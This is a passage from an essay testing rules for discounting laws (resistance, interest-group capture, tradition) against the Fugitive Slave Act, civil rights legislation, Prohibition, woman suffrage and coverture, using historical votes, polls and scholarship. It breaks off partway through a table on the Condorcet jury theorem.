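| Jury acquittals | Juries may exclude whole groups |
| Protest | Fear can keep people silent |
| Polls | None before 1935 in the United States |

Acquittals can be especially misleading as evidence against a law. In September 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two men of murdering Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy. The verdict is evidence of how those jurors valued a Black child's life, but it's hardly a reason to discount the law against murder.

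Timing is a bigger problem, because people can't disobey a law until it exists. A version of the rule that avoids hindsight has to forecast resistance from opposition that was already visible. One simple forecast uses the votes of legislators from the region where the law will mainly take effect, since they have reason to know what their voters will tolerate. The law's weight is the share of those votes cast in its favor.

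The Fugitive Slave Act took effect mainly in the free states. Of the free-state members of Congress who voted on it, 34 supported it and 87 opposed it, so the weight is 0.28 and the forecast flags the Act. Other evidence available in September 1850 supports this result, including the state laws that had closed Northern jails to slaveholders and the Act's provision for guards against rescuers.

### How Northerners resisted the 1850 act

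The forecast was right, although the best-known figures seem at first to contradict it. In *The Slave Catchers* (1970), the historian Stanley Campbell listed 332 fugitive cases from the 1850s. Federal officials heard 191 of them and sent 157 people (82%) back to slavery. Campbell concluded that they had enforced the law faithfully.

Wingert checked these cases against digitized newspapers and court files. Campbell had counted some people twice and included kidnappings and state hearings unrelated to the federal law. The corrected list has 135 people, of whom officials returned 107. That is still 79%, so a person who came before a federal commissioner usually lost.

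Few people who escaped slavery had a federal hearing. By the estimates Wingert uses, between 1,000 and 3,000 people a year escaped to the free states, so federal officials returned at most about 1% of them. Slaveholders seized others without a hearing. Even so, Pinsker (2018), in *After 1850*, estimates that people who reached the free states were at least ten times more likely to stay free than to be caught.

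The law's sponsor in the Senate, James Mason, had wanted one to three commissioners in every Northern county, but only about forty ever handled a case. In Detroit, a commissioner turned a Tennessee slaveholder away, admitting that the public was against the law and that he would lose money and reputation by enforcing it. One in Columbus, Ohio, told two Kentuckians to seize the people they wanted themselves, then locked his office and galloped out of town. He resigned soon afterwards. (He later said he had gone to look at some land.)

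Four commissioners accounted for half of all the returns. One of them, Richard McAllister of Harrisburg, lost his law practice and his standing in his church, and activists nearly burned down his house.

Most resistance took place inside the hearing rooms. Black-led vigilance committees watched the courthouses and sent for lawyers, who represented two-thirds of the accused and prolonged hearings that Congress had meant to be quick. The delays were expensive for slaveholders. One from Virginia spent $1,450 to recover two people, whom he then sold for $1,500.

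Some resistance was violent. In 1851, crowds in Boston, Syracuse and Christiana, Pennsylvania, freed a total of six people, and a Maryland slaveholder died at Christiana. Prosecutors charged nearly 75 people over these rescues, 38 of them with treason, and convicted one. In 1854, an Indiana jury convicted a man of obstructing the law, fined him $50 and sentenced him to one hour in the courtroom. Historians' counts of rescues vary with the definition. Campbell found 19 successful rescues, while Lois Horton has identified more than 80 well-publicized rescues and attempts.

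State governments also resisted. Pinsker cites a catalog of seventy personal liberty laws that fourteen free states passed between the 1780s and the 1860s to protect people accused of escaping slavery. Under Pennsylvania's version, a judge sentenced the slave catcher George Alberti to ten years' hard labor for kidnapping a free-born child, though Alberti served less than two years before receiving a pardon.

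Wisconsin went furthest in resisting the Fugitive Slave Act. In 1854 a crowd broke Joshua Glover out of a Milwaukee jail, and he escaped to Canada. Federal officials prosecuted Sherman Booth, an abolitionist editor who had rallied the crowd, but Wisconsin's supreme court held the Act unconstitutional and ordered Booth's release. The United States Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859). Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that the national government could not have lasted a year if states could obstruct federal law in this way. Wisconsin's legislature responded by declaring the decision void.

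The resistance rule therefore clearly succeeds in flagging the Act, but this doesn't show that the resisters believed in racial equality. Illinois had laws against Black migrants, and Cairo, at the state's southern tip, was in a strongly proslavery district. Yet when armed Missourians came to Cairo in 1857 to carry off Black residents as runaways, some of the town's white citizens fought them off. Many Northerners resented slaveholders' power over the federal government more than they cared about the people slaveholders were chasing. Their resistance is good evidence that they rejected this law, but much weaker evidence of what they would have replaced it with.

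### How white Southerners resisted civil rights

The same rule would have discounted the Reconstruction Amendments. White mobs killed dozens of Black people in Memphis in 1866 and dozens more in New Orleans that summer, two years before the Fourteenth Amendment became law. The Ku Klux Klan, which former Confederates founded soon after the war, whipped and murdered Black voters and their white allies. Congress passed three Enforcement Acts in 1870 and 1871, and President Ulysses Grant suspended habeas corpus in nine South Carolina counties so the army could hold suspects. The killing continued, and in 1873 white attackers killed dozens of Black men at Colfax, Louisiana, many after they had surrendered. Prosecutors won three convictions, but the Supreme Court ruled for the defendants in 1876.

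The Civil Rights Act of 1875 banned racial discrimination in inns, theaters and public transport. Many businesses ignored it, and enforcement depended largely on lawsuits by the people they turned away. In 1883 the Supreme Court struck down the ban by eight votes to one, with Harlan dissenting. The majority held that Congress had no power to forbid discrimination by private businesses.

Resistance became better organized after the Supreme Court ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). In 1956 about 100 Southern members of Congress signed the Southern Manifesto, which called the decision an abuse of judicial power and praised states that intended to resist it lawfully. *475 Legislative Actions Pertain to Race, Schools* (Flake, 1964) counted the measures on school segregation that 17 Southern and border states adopted in the decade after *Brown*.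 About 95% came from the 11 former Confederate states, and Louisiana alone adopted 131.

Prince Edward County, Virginia, closed its public schools in 1959 to avoid integrating them and kept them closed until 1964. White children went to a private academy, while most Black children had no regular schooling for four years.

The newspaper page that carried Flake's count also printed yearly figures for the 11 states.

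| School year | Black pupils in schools with white pupils | Share of all Black pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 23 | 0.001% |
| 1955–56 | 2,782 | 0.12% |
| 1956–57 | 3,514 | 0.14% |
| 1957–58 | 3,829 | 0.15% |
| 1958–59 | 3,456 | 0.13% |
| 1959–60 | 4,216 | 0.16% |
| 1960–61 | 4,308 | 0.16% |
| 1961–62 | 6,725 | 0.24% |
| 1962–63 | 12,868 | 0.45% |
| 1963–64 | 34,110 | 1.18% |

In the six border states and Washington, where most districts complied, the share had reached 55% by 1963–64.

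Later figures use a stricter measure, the share of Black pupils in majority-white schools. In the South, that share was 2.3% in 1964, according to Common Dreams' *As Diversity in Schools Increases, So Does Segregation* (2014). PBS's *The Return of School Segregation in Eight Charts* reports that it was a little over 23% in 1968 and peaked at 43.5% in 1988.

### Scoring the Civil Rights Act of 1964

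The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in hotels, restaurants, employment and federally funded programs. Much of the South visibly opposed it. The House first passed it in February by 290 to 130. According to *House Clears Bipartisan 1964 Bill, 290-130*, Northern Democrats favored it by 141 to 4 and Southern Democrats opposed it by 92 to 11. The Senate passed it in June by 73 to 27, after a filibuster that, by the U.S. Senate's own account, kept it debating for sixty days. Senators from the former Confederacy voted 21 to 1 against the bill, and the other senators voted 72 to 6 in favor.

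If an analyst treats the South as the region where the Act would mainly take effect, the forecast from the Senate vote gives the Act a weight of 0.05. This is a false alarm, and the weight is far lower than the Fugitive Slave Act's 0.28.

Polls give a more mixed result. In September 1964 Gallup found that 66% of white Southerners disapproved of the Act and 24% approved. Treating disapproval as resistance gives a weight of 0.34, so the rule still flags the Act. But 96% of Black Americans approved, and Black Southerners made up about 22% of the South's voting-age population, according to voter figures in *Final House Action*. If Black Southerners answered as Black Americans did nationally, about 52% of all Southern adults disapproved. That raises the weight to 0.48, and the rule no longer flags the Act. Most of the rule's failure here therefore comes from treating white Southerners' views as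 those of the whole South.

These polls came two months too late to score the law at enactment, but another Gallup review reports that most Americans supported it before passage.

The forecast also overestimated how much white Southerners would disobey. The governor of Mississippi told people not to comply. But in mid-July the *New York Times*, quoted by Gallup, reported that the white South as a whole, including some leaders who had fought the Act's section on hotels and restaurants bitterly, was complying with that section. There were exceptions, as in Americus, Georgia, where a white mob attacked an integrated group that had just eaten at a restaurant. An analyst who scored the Act by compliance at lunch counters would get a very different weight from one who scored it by compliance in schools.

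### Telling the two episodes apart

| Feature | Fugitive Slave Act | School desegregation and the 1964 act |
|---|---|---|
| Support in Congress from the resisting region | 34 of 121 votes | 1 of 22 senators |
| State legislation | Personal liberty laws | About 450 acts and resolutions |
| Official defiance | Wisconsin's court held the Act void | Several legislatures declared *Brown* void |
| Constitutional argument | States' rights | States' rights |
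| Juries | Rarely convicted rescuers | Rarely convicted segregationists of violence |
| Deaths | A slaveholder and a deputy marshal | Black children and civil rights workers, among others |
| Compliance | About 1% of people who escaped, at most, returned by officials | 1.2% of Black pupils in schools with white pupils after ten years |

The two episodes look alike on most of these features, and even the legal answer was the same. When Arkansas officials refused to carry out *Brown*, the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) and cited *Ableman v. Booth*, the decision that had upheld the Fugitive Slave Act against Wisconsin.

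Abolitionist crowds and segregationists both killed people, so violence doesn't fully distinguish the two cases. Segregationists killed more, including four girls in a Birmingham church in 1963. But a rule that excluded all violent resistance would also exclude people who fought off slave catchers.

An observer might look instead at whom the defiant officials represented. In November 1964, 73% of eligible white adults in the 11 Southern states were registered to vote, compared with 43% of Black adults. In Mississippi the figures were 70% and 7%. Southern officials' defiance was therefore poor evidence of what Black Southerners thought. But most Northern states also denied Black men an equal vote in 1850, so this test alone would count against the personal liberty laws too.

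The most useful evidence is probably what the people at the center of each dispute did. Thousands of people escaped from slavery to the North, and hardly anyone moved South to become a slave. Black Southerners marched for civil rights laws and risked their jobs to register to vote. But that evidence helps only someone who assumes that Black Americans' wishes count, and the affected-parties rule needs the same assumption.

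### Counting the whole nation

Segregationists were a minority in the country, so one way to fix the rule is to measure resistance nationally. In Gallup's September poll, 31% of American adults disapproved of the 1964 act. That gives the act a weight of 0.69, which removes the false alarm.

The repaired rule may no longer discount the Fugitive Slave Act, though. Northern voters disliked the Act, but in 1852, as Pinsker notes, both major parties endorsed the Compromise of 1850, including the Act, in their platforms. Together they won about 95% of the presidential vote. An observer in September 1850 could not have known this, but the only national tally available then was the vote in Congress, which had passed the Act.

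Counting opposition nationally doesn't clearly keep the Civil Rights Act of 1875 from being discounted either. Four of the five cases the Supreme Court decided together in 1883 came from California, Kansas, Missouri and New York, so it wasn't only white Southerners who ignored the law. An outgoing Congress had passed it after voters had elected a Democratic majority to the next House. In the 1960s, national opinion was still sometimes against the civil rights movement. UConn Today's *The Civil Rights Act of 1964 Revisited* cites a 1963 poll in which 60% of Americans had an unfavorable view of the March on Washington.

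Choosing the nation also takes a side in the dispute. Slaveholders wanted national power in 1850 because they could win in Congress, while segregationists in the 1950s preferred state power because they could win in state capitals such as Richmond and Jackson. An analyst who picks the nation because it gives the right answer for 1964 is fitting the rule to a known answer. The analyst could instead defend the choice on the principle that all Americans belong to one political community and count equally in it, but many of the resisters rejected that moral claim.

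### Counting only the people burdened

Another repair is to consider only the people who bear a law's main burden. This works well for the Fugitive Slave Act. People who had escaped from slavery resisted it with lawyers, flight and sometimes guns, and few free Black Northerners supported it. The repair also helps with Jim Crow statutes, which most white people obeyed without complaint. In 1955 and 1956, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, refused to ride the city's segregated buses for more than a year, and their boycott would have counted heavily under this repair.

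The repair gives a worse result for the 1964 act, because the people the act restricted were the owners, employers and officials who wanted to discriminate, and they were also the people resisting it. Counting only them would push the weight well below the 0.34 for white Southerners in general. The Reconstruction Amendments present the same problem, since their heaviest burdens fell on former slaveholders and on white voters who had to share power.

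A restaurant owner in 1964 would have said that the Civil Rights Act took away control of his own property. An analyst could reply that losing the power to exclude others is not a real burden, but that is the same kind of moral judgment that the British act against slave ships required.

### Weighting resistance by its cost

A last way to repair the rule is to give more weight to resistance that puts the resister at risk. This is appealing because running away from a plantation was much harder than signing a manifesto. People who escaped risked whipping, sale or death, and the students who sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960 risked beatings and jail. Southern politicians, by contrast, often benefited politically from defiance. Orval Faubus, the governor of Arkansas, used the National Guard in 1957 to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school, and then won four more terms.

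Later events suggest that some Southern resistance did depend on costing little. Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2007) found in *From Brown to Busing* that nearly 75% of Southern school districts still had no Black pupils in school with white pupils in 1964. The Civil Rights Act then barred discrimination in programs that received federal money, and in 1965 Congress greatly increased federal aid to schools. The median Southern district stood to gain about 20% of its existing budget by complying. Poorer districts, which had more aid at stake, were particularly likely to desegregate between 1964 and 1968, and most of the desegregation achieved by 1976 was complete by 1970. Cascio and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the money caused the change, but the pattern fits people who preferred segregation and would not pay much for it. A score for July 1964 can't use this later evidence.

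Weighting resistance by the hardship it brought would reduce the weight given to the Northern resisters, because sympathetic neighbors made their defiance easier. John Hossack, an Illinois abolitionist, spent ten days in a Chicago jail in 1860, and his jailers let him out every night to dine with his supporters. Most of the weight would then go to resistance by the people who had escaped and the Black activists who protected them, and that may be appropriate.

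The repair fails badly on the Thirteenth Amendment. Southern states had seceded largely to protect slavery, and more than 250,000 Confederate soldiers died in the war that followed. Measured by what resisters lost, no American law has faced stronger opposition than emancipation, and an observer in December 1865 would have known this. Many of those soldiers were conscripts, so not every death is evidence of conviction, but many others had volunteered. To keep the amendment's weight high, the analyst would have to disregard sacrifices people made to keep others enslaved, even sincere ones.

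## Interest-group capture and national Prohibition

The capture rule discounts a law that an organized group has shaped to serve its own aims. Applying it requires evidence about who got the law passed and what they stood to gain. Because the rule is used to score laws at enactment, the score cannot reflect the fact that millions of Americans broke the alcohol ban after it took effect in 1920. Prohibition is a hard case for the rule because one of the most effective lobbies in American history campaigned for the ban, but legislators also approved it by very large majorities.

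### Why small groups often win

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest don't always act on it together. Everyone benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they contributed, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Small groups have less of this problem because each member has more at stake and can see who isn't contributing.

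Suppose the Quay Trading Act costs each of the town's 10,000 adults $3 a year in higher fish prices and earns each of the guild's 20 members $1,000. The town loses $30,000 and the guild gains $20,000, so the Act does more harm than good. But hardly anyone will spend an evening at a council meeting over $3, while a guild member will gladly help pay for a lawyer.

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit and give political parties votes and resources in return. He took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organize better than consumers (ProMarket, 2021). One of Stigler's examples was the quota on imported oil, which he thought cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The official reason was national defense, but a tariff would have served that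 purpose more cheaply. Quotas suited the refiners better than a cash subsidy, which they would have had to share with every new firm that entered the business.

Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his examples. He tested whether occupations with more members, or more members in large cities, obtained licensing laws sooner. More than half of the effects he estimated were not statistically significant.

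*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) added that selfish and moral campaigners often want the same law. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for religious reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they closed legal competitors. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) advises checking a law's details for signs of selfish support. Bootleggers would back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not a ban on drinking it. Stricter standards for new factories than for existing ones are another clue.

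### A checklist and a stricter standard

There is no agreed list of red flags for capture, as ProMarket notes, but these theories suggest five signs that an observer could look for at enactment:

1. An organized group led the campaign for the law.
2. The group put pressure on lawmakers or officials, for example with votes, money or ready-made bills.
3. Important backers expected to gain money.
4. The people who would lose were scattered and unorganized.
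5. The law's details protect existing firms from new rivals.

If *n* is the number of signs present, the discount weight is

*w* = 1 − *n* / 5.

At the threshold of 0.4, the checklist flags any law with at least four signs. The Quay Trading Act has all five, so its weight is 0. A shorter version uses only the first two signs, which are the easiest to find in newspapers, and sets the weight at 1 − *n* / 2.

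Both versions are crude by the standard of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), in which Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars often treat a plausible story of capture as proof. One favorite piece of evidence is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who later became attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of railroad regulation, because the regulators would increasingly come to see things the railroads' way. The letter records an interested party's prediction but doesn't show that it came true.

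Carpenter and Moss require three things before anyone diagnoses capture.

1. **A defined public interest.** The definition must be specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong. An analyst might use what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, or total costs and benefits as economists measure them. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these.
2. **A shift away from it.** Policy must have moved from the public interest toward the group's interest. To show this, an analyst needs some idea of what lawmakers would have done without the group.
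3. **Action and intent.** The group must have sought the shift, and its efforts must plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it. Letters, testimony and spending records can help here. A motive is not enough, and neither is the fact that the group benefited.

They accept that this standard will miss some real cases, since groups seldom document their efforts against the public. Their definition mainly concerns industries that capture their own regulators, but they allow that unions or activists can capture regulators too. Including these other groups matters for Prohibition because the law shut down the brewers, distillers and saloons that made up the regulated industry.

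### How the Eighteenth Amendment passed

The Anti-Saloon League began in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893 and worked mainly through Protestant churches. It campaigned only on alcohol, while other opponents of alcohol had taken up many causes. The Prohibition Party, for example, also had positions on forest conservation and the post office, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The League supported politicians of either party who would vote against alcohol, even if they drank, and campaigned against those who wouldn't. Its founder, Howard Hyde Russell, said its purpose was to administer "political retribution." In 1905 the League campaigned against Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had weakened one of its bills. Herrick lost, although the other Republicans running for state office won.

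The League first called publicly for a constitutional amendment in November 1913 (Kyvig 1979, *Repealing National Prohibition*). In December 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 in favor of one, far short of the required two-thirds. The League then worked to elect more dry candidates, and the 1916 elections gave it the votes it needed.

The brewers had their own lobby, which was older and richer. Lamme's *The Brewers' Battle Against Prohibition, 1909-1919* traces the United States Brewers' Association to 1862, when brewers wanted to influence federal tax policy. Its later Barley Campaign courted groups that tended to vote dry. According to Smith (2018), brewers also tried to get the public to see beer as distinct from whiskey. But their political spending became an embarrassment. In 1916, several Texas breweries paid large penalties after the state accused them of spending illegally on elections.

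Many brewers thought the government couldn't afford to lose their taxes. Boudreaux and Pritchard, in *The Price of Prohibition* (1994), estimate that taxes on all alcohol made up about a third of federal revenue in the decades before the war. The National WWI Museum and Memorial's claim that beer taxes alone made up 70% around 1900 is much too high. The income tax, which the League had supported, then made alcohol taxes less important. Its share of federal revenue rose from about 16% in 1916 to almost two-thirds in 1918. In October 1917, two months before it proposed Prohibition, Congress passed the law behind most of this increase. Boudreaux and Pritchard conclude that the new revenue allowed Congress to afford Prohibition. The dates fit, but the country was also at war by then, so the two causes are hard to separate.

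The war helped the League in other ways. Supporters of a ban argued that grain should feed soldiers and allies instead of going into beer. Many leading brewers had German names, and their association had given money to the National German-American Alliance, which had opposed both Prohibition and American entry into the war.

The Senate approved the Eighteenth Amendment on 1 August 1917 by 65 to 20. On 17 December the House approved a revised version by 282 to 128, eight votes more than it needed. UPI (1917) reported that the majority included 141 Democrats and 137 Republicans. Every attempt to exempt beer and light wine failed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 5* says opponents warned that the ban would be hard to enforce wherever most people supported drinking. Mississippi ratified first, on 8 January 1918, and the thirty-sixth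 state completed ratification on 16 January 1919. Only Connecticut and Rhode Island never ratified.

### Scoring Prohibition in January 1919

Prohibition clearly has the first two signs on the checklist. The third is arguable. John D. Rockefeller gave the League money, and many employers hoped sober workers would have fewer accidents and produce more. But these gains were uncertain, and most of the League's churchgoing supporters had no business to protect. Actual bootleggers would profit from the ban, but there is little evidence that they helped pass it. Yandle's example concerned Sunday closing laws, not Prohibition.

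The fourth sign is absent because the brewers and distillers faced ruin and were well organized. This reverses Stigler's pattern, since the heaviest costs fell on a few rich firms while the promised benefits were for everyone. The law's details are harder to interpret. The amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcohol but not buying or drinking it, as Yandle's bootleggers would want. But reformers also had a reason to make this distinction, because they blamed the seller more than the drinker. The law also couldn't protect legal sellers from new competitors, since it shut them all down.

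The weight is therefore 0.6, or 0.4 if employers' hopes count as an expected gain. Neither figure is below the threshold, so the full checklist does not flag Prohibition. The shorter version gives Prohibition a weight of 0 and flags it.

Carpenter and Moss's standard is harder to apply. The League's actions and intentions are easy to establish, because it announced both. *Constitutional Blemishes* (Schrad 2007) also gives some idea of what might have happened without the League. It describes several rival policies, including high license fees, local votes on whether to allow saloons, and Sweden's "Gothenburg system," in which a local trust of respectable citizens ran the bars and gave the profits to public causes, so nobody had a reason to sell more drink. The Committee of Fifty, a group of researchers who studied the alcohol problem from 1893 to 1905, recommended a similar arrangement. National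 Prohibition was much stricter than these policies, so policy did move a long way toward what the League wanted.

Whether Prohibition moved policy away from the public interest depends on how the public interest is defined. If it is what most voters want, an analyst has to know whether most voters wanted the ban. If it is the balance of costs and benefits, an analyst in 1919 would have had to forecast how much less people would drink and how much crime the ban would create. An opponent who predicted poor enforcement would have reached a different answer from the Anti-Saloon League.

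The League's influence is also uncertain. Schrad points out that by 1920 nine other countries in Europe and North America had prohibition without the League's help. The League probably accounted for an appreciable part of the American result, particularly its form as a constitutional amendment. But the second step remains unproven, so capture is not established under the stricter standard.

### Heavy pressure and large majorities

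The lobbying is a reason to discount the Prohibition amendment, because a threatened legislator may vote against his own voters' wishes. But the votes look like a reason to trust it. Large majorities in both houses of Congress approved the amendment, and 46 of the 48 state legislatures ratified it, with roughly four in five of the state legislators who voted supporting it.

Both signals can come from the same cause. Suppose a district has 10,000 voters. One thousand vote only on alcohol and will support whichever candidate is dry. The other 9,000 are evenly split between the parties and vote on other issues, although 60% of them prefer to keep the saloons open. Each candidate needs the 1,000 to win, so both promise to vote dry. If every district is like this one, the legislature will be unanimously dry in a state where 54% of voters are wet.

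Some states seem to have come close to interest-group capture. In November 1918 voters in California and Missouri rejected statewide prohibition, yet both legislatures ratified the national amendment two months later. Ohio's voters approved a state ban that November with only about 51% of the vote, and their legislators then ratified the amendment by more than two to one. All of this was known by the day the thirty-sixth state ratified. An analyst scoring the amendment should therefore give more weight to the referendums than to the legislative margins.

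Despite the referendums, the dry cause was more than a small faction. Many other states had adopted their own bans by popular vote, and the League's threats worked only because a great many voters were prepared to carry them out. Stigler's theory allows for this, since he expected democracies to satisfy many strongly felt preferences of minorities. Such preferences are also evidence of what people value.

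Schrad gives further grounds for taking the movement seriously. In 2007 he called Prohibition an antiprogressive measure, but his later book, *Smashing the Liquor Machine*, argues that temperance belonged with other campaigns for justice. According to a Publishers Weekly review, he finds extensive links between temperance and abolition, socialism, universal suffrage and labor rights, and counts Mahatma Gandhi among the movement's champions. Many supporters saw the liquor trade as a business that grew rich by impoverishing families.

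This makes it less plausible that Prohibition served only a narrow interest. But people who opposed saloons did not necessarily want a total ban written into the Constitution. Some would presumably have accepted the Swedish system, but the League did not offer legislators that choice.

### Evasion and repeal

Nobody kept reliable records of alcohol consumption during Prohibition, so economists estimate it from deaths, arrests and hospital admissions linked to drinking. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to between 60% and 70% within several years. It stayed near that level just after repeal and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

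These figures don't show how much of the fall the ban caused. Miron (1999) concluded in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may have increased it. Dills and Miron later estimated that constitutional prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, by about 10% to 20%. Deaths from cirrhosis had already fallen before 1920, partly because of the war and perhaps because of earlier restrictions, so estimates of the ban's effect depend on how researchers treat that earlier decline.

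Widespread evasion turned some public figures against the law. Kyvig recounts that in March 1926 Senator James Wadsworth of New York told a friend that Prohibition was getting worse every day and would disgrace the whole government.

Repeal also had organized backers. Wealthy industrialists, among them the du Ponts, supported the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment because they hoped that taxes on alcohol would reduce taxes on their companies and incomes. The association had learned from the brewers' mistakes, and All About Beer reports that it limited contributions from beer interests to 5 percent of its budget.

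The Depression made the tax argument much stronger. Boudreaux and Pritchard found that real income tax receipts fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1933. They quote a leader of the repeal fight in the House, who said in 1934 that without the promise of revenue, repeal would have taken at least another ten years. The du Ponts and their peers did not get the lower tax rates they wanted, although most other taxpayers did.

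In February 1933 the House voted for repeal by 289 to 121, almost the same margin by which it had voted for Prohibition. This time Congress sent the amendment to state conventions instead of legislatures, and voters chose the delegates. About 73% of voters supported repeal, which took effect in December 1933.

Munger and Schaller (1997), in *The Prohibition-Repeal Amendments*, compared state support for Prohibition and for its repeal. They argue that alcohol producers failed to mobilize effectively in 1919 and that the alliance of moral and economic arguments that had passed Prohibition broke apart by 1933, but that citizens' preferences did not change wholesale between those years. Their regression analysis, with each state as one observation, broadly supports this account.

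If they are right, the majorities of 1919 exaggerated how many people wanted the ban, and the pressure signs were a useful warning. But the 1919 figures come from legislators and the 1933 figures from ordinary voters, so the gap between them may partly reflect who was voting. People could also have kept the same values and learned that the ban did not work, in which case Prohibition deserved its weight as evidence of what they wanted.

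### The woman suffrage lobby

Woman suffrage campaigners used many of the same methods as the League. The National American Woman Suffrage Association claimed about two million members. Its Washington lobbyists kept a file on every member of Congress, with notes on family, friends and past votes. In 1918 it campaigned against hostile senators and helped defeat John Weeks of Massachusetts. Its funds included a bequest of roughly a million dollars from the publisher Miriam Leslie. The smaller National Woman's Party picketed the White House and urged voters to punish the party in power.

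Congress proposed the Nineteenth Amendment in June 1919, after votes of 304 to 89 in the House and 56 to 25 in the Senate. The table includes scores for the amendment, Prohibition, the repeal of Prohibition, and the oil quotas Stigler discussed, which became compulsory in 1959.

| Sign | Oil quotas | Prohibition | Woman suffrage | Repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized group led the campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
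| Group put pressure on lawmakers or officials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Important backers expected to gain money | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Losers were scattered and unorganized | Yes | No | No | No |
| Details protect existing firms | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Weight, all five signs** | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Weight, first two signs only** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shorter version flags all four measures, so it produces a false alarm on woman suffrage. Women who couldn't vote had little chance of changing the Constitution unless they organized and pressured men who could vote. A rule that counts organization and pressure against a law is therefore likely to discount almost any reform that faces serious opposition, but not a law that the powerful could pass without visible effort.

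Carpenter and Moss's standard doesn't clearly avoid this mistake either. The suffragists acted deliberately, and their efforts plausibly changed the result. If the public interest is whatever democratic majorities repeatedly choose, an opponent could have pointed out that male voters in New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts rejected woman suffrage in 1915. (New York's men approved it two years later.) The analyst can reply that a majority of men is not a majority of adults, but must build that into the definition of the public interest before the test begins.

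### Asking who gains materially

The full checklist does better because three of its five signs concern gains and losses. It flags the oil quotas but not the Nineteenth Amendment. Some of the suffragists' opponents also had money at stake. Brewers helped fund campaigns against woman suffrage because they expected women to vote for prohibition, and some manufacturers feared that women would vote to restrict child labor.

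The margin is narrow, however. Many suffragists argued that the vote would bring working women better wages and safer factories. If that counts as an expected gain, the suffrage amendment's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and raising the threshold to 0.5 would then flag it. Reforms that help poor or exploited people usually bring them money, so a rule that treats every material gain as suspicious will penalize the movements of the poorest people most.

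The opposite mistake is just as possible, because a group can impose its views on everyone else without profiting from it. The Anti-Saloon League's most devoted supporters came close to doing that. Asking who profits helps to distinguish groups that seek financial gain from groups that act on moral conviction, but it doesn't show whether the second kind represents the public.

Stigler's theory suggests the narrower question of whether a law keeps competitors out. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The oil quotas kept competitors out, and so does the Quay Trading Act. The Nineteenth Amendment did the reverse by admitting millions of new voters to elections that men had controlled. An observer could tell this from the text of each law without knowing what later generations would think.

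But some laws that limit competition are worth having. In the late nineteenth century, organized doctors pressed American states to require medical licenses. The doctors gained from fewer competitors, the patients who would pay higher fees were scattered and unorganized, and some of the laws exempted doctors who had already practiced for a certain number of years. The licensing laws show all five signs, so the checklist gives them a weight of 0, the same as the oil quotas. Yet most patients probably want the state to check that a surgeon is qualified.

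## Age and ubiquity of a rule, and the case of coverture

The tradition rule gives more weight to laws that are widespread or old. It builds on the idea that many separate legislatures seem unlikely to have made the same mistake. Someone who suspects capture in medical licensing, for example, might be reassured that every American state now licenses doctors. Coverture, the doctrine that merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's, is a severe test of the rule because it was centuries old and in force across most of the English-speaking world when legislatures began to dismantle it in 1839.

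The ubiquity version of the rule sets the discount weight at

*w* = *J* / *N*,

where *N* is the number of comparable jurisdictions and *J* is the number that have the law. The age version sets it at *y* / 100, where *y* is the number of years the law has been in force, and counts any result above 1 as 1. If 3 of 20 nearby ports have a monopoly like the Quay Trading Act's, the Act's ubiquity weight is 0.15. Its age weight on the day of the vote is 0.

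### The case for inherited rules

Edmund Burke gave the classic argument for tradition in 1790, in his attack on the French Revolution. He argued that each person's stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages" (quoted in Sunstein 2008, *Due Process Traditionalism*). A long-lived custom has had many supporters, and together they probably knew more than any one reformer.

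The economist Friedrich Hayek relied on the survival of customs instead of numbers. He thought that groups with useful customs, such as respect for property and promises, grew faster than others, even though nobody understood why the customs worked. Sunstein replies that anyone who makes this argument has to say what selects good customs and what "good" means. Biologists can answer both questions, because natural selection favors whatever reproduces, but a custom can last because it suits the people with the power to change it.

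Eric Posner and Sunstein applied the argument from numbers to legislation in "The Law of Other States" (2006). They argued that a state can learn from what most other states do if those states made real judgments about the question, face similar conditions and decided independently.

### Fifty-one independent votes

The mathematical basis for this claim is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter must have the same probability of being right, that probability must exceed 0.5, and whether one voter is right must be statistically independent of whether the others are. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters, which must be odd, and approaches 1.

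For *n* voters, that probability is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where *k* is the number of voters who are right, C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them, and the sum runs from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Suppose 51 ports each decide whether a fish monopoly suits their residents, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 93% of the time.

Copying destroys this advantage quickly. In one standard model, every voter except an "opinion leader" copies the leader with some fixed probability and otherwise decides alone. The table applies that model to the 51 ports.

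| Chance that each port copies the leader | Chance that the majority is right |
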